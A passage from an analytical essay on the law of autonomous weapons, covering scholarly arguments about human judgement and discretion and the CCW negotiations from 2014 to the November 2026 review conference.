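The two sides also read the word "humanity" differently. The Martens Clause, which first appeared in a Hague Convention of 1899 and is now in Additional Protocol I, keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty addresses. The clause let campaigners present a moral objection as a legal one. Human Rights Watch and IHRC argued that it applies to weapons without human control because existing treaties do not specifically address them. They said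 that humanity requires compassion, which machines cannot feel.

Anderson, Reisner and Waxman did not discuss the clause by name, but they disputed both steps of the argument. They thought the law of armed conflict already covered these weapons, and they read humanity as a duty to choose the methods that best protect people, whether a human or a machine carries them out. Human Rights Watch and the clinic took their definition of humanity from the Red Cross's statement of its fundamental principles. That statement describes the spirit of a relief movement, so it is weak evidence of what states meant in a treaty on war. The appeal to public conscience is harder to dismiss, because by 2015 at least a dozen governments had described human control over weapons as necessary, although a government can say that and still oppose any new rule.

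### The duty to keep deciding

In *An Administrative Law Approach to the Problem of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the Israeli law professors Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti tried to find a legal basis for the objection that did not depend on compassion. They posted their draft in September 2014, the month Anderson and Waxman announced their article with Reisner, so probably neither paper was a reply to the other. A later version, *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare* (2016), is subtitled "why autonomous weapons systems are unlawful". In April 2016 Lieblich summarised the argument for the parties to the CCW in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*.

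Lieblich's argument begins with the claim that in most wars today a state fights an armed group, often on territory that no effective government controls. In his view, the attacking state has so much power over the people there that it resembles an administration dealing with individuals. Administrative law requires officials to consider each case and forbids them to bind their discretion in advance, partly out of respect for the person affected and partly because nobody can foresee every case. Lieblich found a similar duty in Additional Protocol I, which requires armies to take "constant care" to spare civilians. He read this as a duty to keep exercising discretion until the last moment before firing. He argued that an autonomous weapon cannot do this because it follows decisions its programmers made earlier.

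Under the approach of Reisner and his co-authors, commanders would do most of this work before launch. Lieblich objected that if a weapon is sophisticated enough to apply the law in a complicated setting, its commander probably cannot predict what it will do, and so has not really decided. If the commander can predict exactly what it will do, he argued, the weapon is too simple to apply the law there. And if the commander can adjust it until the last minute, it may not be autonomous at all.

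The dilemma is persuasive for a city but less so for the open sea, where a simple, predictable weapon may be enough to satisfy the law. Lieblich replied that such empty battlefields are rare, and that even enemy soldiers may be owed some discretion, since one may be wounded and out of the fight. He acknowledged that this wider duty towards enemy soldiers was perhaps still a proposal for what the law should be. The administrative model also fits a war between two regular armies poorly, because neither governs the other.

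Soldiers do not always exercise the discretion that machines would need under this argument. Military discipline requires them to carry out most orders without reconsidering whether the attack is wise, and to refuse orders that are plainly unlawful. A defender of autonomous weapons could argue that a machine only needs to recognise when it must stop. Lieblich anticipated a similar argument and objected that recognising a difficult case also takes discretion.

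Lieblich's conclusion applies only "as long as" machines lack true discretion, by which he meant the ability to reflect on their own thinking. So he does not favour humans as such, and a machine that could reconsider its decisions might meet his standard. He was describing weapons that run on fixed algorithms. The premise that machines lack discretion is less secure than it was in 2016, because some AI models now reason through a case before acting, though whether that reasoning amounts to discretion is debatable.

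Lieblich was criticising a 2013 article by Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, who had also said that the deploying commander supplies the human judgement. He cited a 2012 essay by Anderson and Waxman, but not their 2014 article with Reisner. Heyns's 2017 article cites the pair's papers of 2012 and 2013, but not the 2014 article either. Both men therefore disputed the neutrality claim without addressing the article that states it most sharply. *Making the Case* cites that article, but on other points. Reisner, Anderson and Waxman, however, directly criticised Heyns's moratorium and Article 36's proposal in the 2014 article.

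Anderson and Waxman returned to the subject without Reisner in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, a chapter in a 2017 Oxford handbook. They set out the arguments on both sides and again concluded that neither morality nor law justified a categorical ban. They still preferred to judge weapons case by case under the law of armed conflict.

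### Real soldiers

Kevin Jon Heller (2023), a scholar of international law, argued that these objections rely on an unrealistic picture of human beings. In his account, critics of autonomous weapons imagine a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, feels no fear or hatred and reliably turns thought into action. Decades of psychological research show that no such person exists, least of all in combat. Heller thought autonomous weapons would eventually comply with the law better than soldiers do. He would let an army use such a weapon only where it would comply at least as well as soldiers would, and he accepted that this might be decades away for close fighting in dense cities.

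This is a serious problem for anyone who argues from results, but less so for Heyns, who had called human compliance with the law "appallingly low" and had assumed for the sake of argument that machines would do better. Heller's evidence weakens Heyns's argument where it relies on deliberation. If frightened and exhausted soldiers seldom deliberate, a rule that requires a human decision may protect something that rarely happens.

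The political theorists Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic replied to Heller in 2025, objecting among other things to his confidence in the technology. They had argued in 2023 that autonomous weapons reproduce the dangers of earlier systematic killing, because such weapons encourage an army to devalue the people it targets and weaken the moral agency of those who do the killing. Comparing error rates would not reveal that kind of harm, at least at first. Their claim is about how institutions change over years, so assessing it requires historical evidence more than weapons tests.

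In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky, who teach law in Israel, accepted Heller's premise for the sake of argument but still opposed autonomous weapons. They pointed out that the law of armed conflict permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but does not oblige them to, and they regarded soldiers' capacity to hold back as central to how the law restrains war. A machine that follows the rules perfectly might therefore kill people whom soldiers would have spared.

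Engineers can build in some restraint of this kind, such as the hard rules that Anderson and Waxman proposed in 2013. But somebody has to think of each rule beforehand, and nobody had written one for the bomber that Stigler spared.

### Results and decisions

The neutrality claim would follow if the law judged only results, since two weapons that destroyed the same targets and killed the same number of civilians would then be equally lawful, whoever or whatever operated them. But the law also requires a certain kind of decision. A commander who shells a village blindly has broken the rules even if, by luck, he hits only soldiers, while one who kills civilians by mistake after taking every reasonable precaution may have done nothing illegal.

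Anderson and colleagues knew this, and their scheme relies on a commander to make that decision. Their neutrality between soldiers and machines makes sense only for what remains to be done after a commander has made the judgements that the law requires. Even then, they need evidence that the machine performs at least as well as soldiers in the conditions of the mission. They also have to show that the commander knew enough at launch for the decision to cover everything the weapon did afterwards. That looks possible for the drone in the valley, but not for the drone that spends a week over a province, however well it scores in tests.

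Opponents who say that existing law already forbids these weapons need to identify the rule that does so. The 1977 Protocol addresses its precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Heyns cited a 1907 Hague Convention that requires combatants to have a person in command. Such provisions assume human decision-makers, as one would expect from their dates, but they do not specify how soon before a strike the human must decide. Lieblich and Benvenisti drew on administrative law to fill this gap, though Lieblich conceded that the law of armed conflict does not refer to it directly.

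Supporters of a new treaty have to persuade governments that a human decision is worth having even when it makes the results worse. They do not have to prove that the weapons are already illegal. In the imaginary test above, worse results would mean three more wrong vehicles hit in every hundred attacks. Heyns was willing to accept extra errors like these and Anderson and Waxman were not, so better data on targeting would not settle the disagreement.

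## What states did from 2014 to 2026

Governments have debated autonomous weapons mainly within the CCW, a 1980 framework convention whose parties add protocols on particular kinds of weapon. The parties, 128 by 2026, decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. Løvold (2026) points out in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that they adopted their most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003. The consensus rule favours whichever government wants to do least, so the absence of a treaty is poor evidence of what most governments want.

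### Three informal meetings

Eighty-seven countries took part in the first expert meeting, from 13 to 16 May 2014, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Nations confront killer robots challenge*. They discussed ethical, legal, military and technical questions but negotiated nothing. According to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, France and the United States thought it was too early even to define the weapons.

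*Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*, by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, described human control as the meeting's main common ground. The chair was more cautious, reporting that many delegations thought the notion of meaningful human control could be useful, a much weaker position than accepting that a person must control each attack.

Matthew Waxman spoke at the meeting, some months before his article with Reisner and Anderson appeared. He told the Arms Control Association afterwards that many states had recognised that existing law "already provides a robust framework" for new weapons. Heyns disagreed and argued that new legal concepts would be necessary. Waxman's presence does not show that the article later influenced anyone's policy. The United States had published its own directive in 2012, so its position could match the article without having been influenced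 by it.

In November 2014 the American delegation said it saw "value in continuing our discussions" (*U.S. Statement at the Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, 2014). The parties agreed to meet again in April 2015. Under their decision, which Reaching Critical Will reproduced, the chair would be personally responsible for the report, so the report would not commit any government to anything.

According to Human Rights Watch, by 2016 nearly every state that had spoken on the subject agreed that a fully autonomous weapon is one without human control. But they used different terms for the missing element. Some wrote of "meaningful human control" and others of "human involvement", while the United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment". The American phrase sets a lower standard, because a commander who thinks carefully before launching a weapon has exercised judgment even if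 nobody controls what it attacks an hour later.

UNA-UK, a British association that belongs to the Campaign, reported that participants at the third meeting, in April 2016, unanimously recommended a formal Group of Governmental Experts. The review conference created the group that December, but did not ask it to draft either the ban that 14 states favoured or the non-binding document on weapons reviews that the United States had proposed.

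### Two versions of the two-tier approach

The group first met in November 2017. It concluded that the law of armed conflict applies fully to autonomous weapons and that states remain responsible for deploying them, according to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*. In 2019 the group adopted 11 guiding principles, which repeated that existing law applies in full.

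This agreement left the main legal dispute open, so states on both sides could sign the guiding principles without changing their minds. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, by Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) of SIPRI, showed that governments still disagreed over whether the law regulates only results or also requires a human decision. It also found that the law has no general rule on how much human involvement is required.

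Many governments moved towards a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended this in 2021, calling for new prohibitions on weapons that behave unpredictably and weapons that target people, with limits on all others. The United States and several allies offered their own version in *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (included in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). Its prohibitions came from existing law, so a government could endorse two tiers without agreeing to ban anything new.

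The United States also kept working outside the CCW. It revised its directive on autonomy in weapons in January 2023, and the next month it launched a political declaration on the military use of AI, a list of voluntary commitments that other governments could endorse.

Campaigners also changed their demand. Human Rights Watch had rejected regulation in favour of an absolute ban. Ten years later, it told the expert group that a draft built on prohibitions and regulations was "a valuable framework", and urged states to adopt that text or a stronger one (Human Rights Watch 2026). It also gave more weight to weapons reviews, which it had once called a distraction in this forum. Its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected to wording that seemed to treat reviews as an extra, when many states have a legal duty to carry them out.

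The Campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots, gave up the complete ban but still insisted on a binding treaty. The change partly answers the objection by Anderson and colleagues that no treaty could separate autonomous weapons from highly automated ones. Negotiators of a two-tier treaty must still separate forbidden weapons from permitted ones, but they can do so by a weapon's predictability or its targets rather than by its degree of autonomy alone. Inspectors would still have trouble checking a weapon's software.

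Support for negotiations grew quickly in 2025 and 2026. In September 2025, 42 states called for talks based on the group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). Stop Killer Robots (2026) reported that more than 70 had said they were ready to negotiate by August 2026. These figures are not comparable with the 2016 count of 14 states that wanted a ban, because a state can be ready to negotiate without wanting a ban.

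### The text of September 2026

The parties had given the expert group a more definite task in November 2023, which was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The elements might therefore end up in a treaty or in a voluntary code. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, wrote a draft that delegations revised over two and a half years and adopted on 4 September 2026.

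The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (2025) described a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by an operator. The final version excludes systems where the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing. It would exclude a missile that steers itself towards a tank its gunner has picked out, but cover a drone sent to find and destroy tanks in a valley.

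The elements also say how states should keep such weapons within the law. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the official documents, states should:

- operate the weapons under a responsible human chain of command;
- limit the types of target, and the duration, area and scale of an operation;
- make it possible, where feasible, to stop or disable a weapon;
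- guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too readily.

Responsibility for using the weapons cannot pass to a machine.

States reached consensus by dropping much of what they had drafted. A week later, several of them complained at a preparatory meeting for the review conference, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria said a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil regretted the loss of references to reliability, predictability and traceability. It also said the text did not recognise an existing prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. If Brazil is right, the text omits a rule very close to the 2014 article's test of uncontrollable effects.

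The ICRC's view of the text also changed. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) praised the draft for capturing areas of real agreement. After the final session, the ICRC said that states had failed to agree on the content of any prohibitions or restrictions and had only confirmed general principles of law.

Delegations disagreed about whether the two-tier approach had survived. Spain and France said it had, and Cuba said it had not. Both readings are reasonable, because the text keeps the structure of prohibitions and regulations, but its prohibitions add little to existing law.

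### The vote and the review conference

On 29 October 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Løvold and 日本時事新聞 both report 163 states in favour, 5 against and 9 abstaining. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, and China abstained. The resolution asked for negotiations but did not specify a binding treaty, so the 163 votes overstate the support for one. The following month, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding treaty in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

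There were three proposals for the next stage when the review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a new protocol drafted within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, proposed two years. The United States wanted five years to work on a non-binding document, with a report to the next review conference in 2031.

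| | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | A protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The American argument resembled the one in the 2014 article. The United States said governments could revise a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomous functions, used properly, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown new legal limits were necessary. Russia went further in September. It saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions, wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion, and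 thought each state should decide for itself how to keep control of its weapons.

Singapore, which also hopes for binding rules, objected that a treaty would do little if the states most capable of building the weapons stayed out. The objection has force, because a CCW protocol binds only the states that join it. Austria answered that without common rules each state would interpret the law in its own way, which would also undermine the law.

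Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel some of the conference's formal meetings, according to the Reuters report in The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The parties never adopted an agenda. They finished before dawn on Saturday 21 November, after arguing overnight over a few words. The conference president told AFP that the decision uses "elaborate" because some countries would not accept "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

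Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) relates that, on the same night, Reuters described an agreement to develop new rules within two years and the Guardian wrote that the talks had collapsed. Both reports were partly right, because the attempt to start treaty negotiations failed and the conference then adopted something weaker.

The parties endorsed the September elements and told the expert group to turn them into an instrument, again by consensus and without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be. The group will consider how existing law applies, what would help states comply with it, and whether the law needs codifying or developing further. In its 2028 report, the group must recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should become a binding protocol. According to Reuters, about 100 countries had wanted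 binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Any one of them can block a recommendation in 2028, as it could in 2026.

### The 2014 proposal beside the record

Reisner, Anderson and Waxman doubted that a ban would work, and by the end of November 2026 the CCW had not adopted one. This is limited support for their prediction, because a few opponents can block a ban under the consensus rule. The Campaign had demanded a complete ban but came to accept that a treaty would permit some autonomous weapons under conditions, which is better evidence for their prediction.

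Their second claim, that existing law should be the foundation, has won the most acceptance. The expert group accepted it in 2017, 2019 and 2026, and the United States and Russia both rely on it. According to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design V* (2026), Israel officially holds that the law of armed conflict applies fully and that legal reviews are the best available way to keep unlawful weapons out of service. States that want a treaty also accept existing law as the foundation but deny that it is enough, and no consensus text has settled whether it is.

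In their 2014 article, Reisner, Anderson and Waxman also expected an international instrument eventually, and states are now writing one. The September elements resemble the fuller version they imagined, and include a means of disabling a weapon, similar to their "kill switch". But they also wanted standards precise enough for engineers to test. In September 2026, France said that testing and evaluation were among the subjects still missing, along with legal reviews of modified weapons. The United States also wanted more work on when a state should review a weapon again after changing it.

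The advice to let practice converge before negotiating has a mixed record. In twelve years of talks without formal treaty negotiations, states reached a common description of the weapons, which France and the United States had considered premature in 2014. But the approach depended on governments comparing their reviews and tests, and in September 2026 the United States and India were still proposing exchanges of national practice as the group's next step. The dispute over binding rules also remained unresolved, and Mexico and Austria argued that more discussion would only repeat it and that negotiators should tackle the remaining differences directly. The 2014 article warned that negotiating earlier could harden positions. Nobody can say whether it would have, but the main opponents' positions hardened even without formal negotiations.

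States differ in how much they publish about their policies on autonomous weapons. The United States has had a public directive since 2012. According to the Lieber Institute, Israeli companies and the Israeli military publish a fair amount about their systems but leave open how much a human operator really decides. The institute found little public information on how Russia designs and tests such weapons, and described China's defence industry as opaque. Russia and China, two of the states whose practice matters most, have therefore contributed little that other states could converge on.

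States departed furthest from the 2014 article by rejecting its neutrality between humans and machines. Reisner and his co-authors had wanted the law to set performance standards that applied equally to both. The September text instead calls for control and human judgement, and the American delegation praised that part as one of the group's two main advances. Russia also calls human control an important part of complying with the law. However, the text ties control to legal compliance, and Italy understood it to allow indirect control. An army that sets a weapon's targets, area and time limit before launch could therefore argue that it has complied. Governments have rejected neutrality as a principle but still allow much of the delegation to machines that the 2014 article defended.

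The three writers had also hoped for rules before armies fielded autonomous weapons in large numbers. Israel's industry is a useful test because its weapons have already been used in combat. The Harop, a drone that crashes into its target, searches an area by itself while a remote operator supervises and can call off the attack. Related weapons in the Harpy family have a more autonomous mode for attacking targets that emit signals, such as radars. Rafael has exported its L-Spike missiles to 41 countries. One operator can supervise up to four of them at once and must authorise each missile's final dive.

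These weapons fit the 2014 forecast that automation would advance one function at a time. Most still leave the decision to a person, so they do not prove that armies have widely fielded fully autonomous weapons. According to the Lieber Institute's analysis, Israeli designs rely on the operator to apply the law, with few technical safeguards if jamming or the pace of battle overwhelms that person. That strengthens the incentive, which Anderson and Waxman described in 2013, to build weapons that need no link to an operator.

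Some armies seem to have taken that step already. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few conflicts, but not widely, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Campaigners have good reason to stress how far the weapons have spread, so they are fairly credible when they say use is still limited. In November 2026, states therefore still had a little time to set rules before the weapons were widely used. But if the expert group recommends a protocol in 2028, states will still have to adopt and ratify it, and those that don't join will be bound only by the law they already had in 2014.
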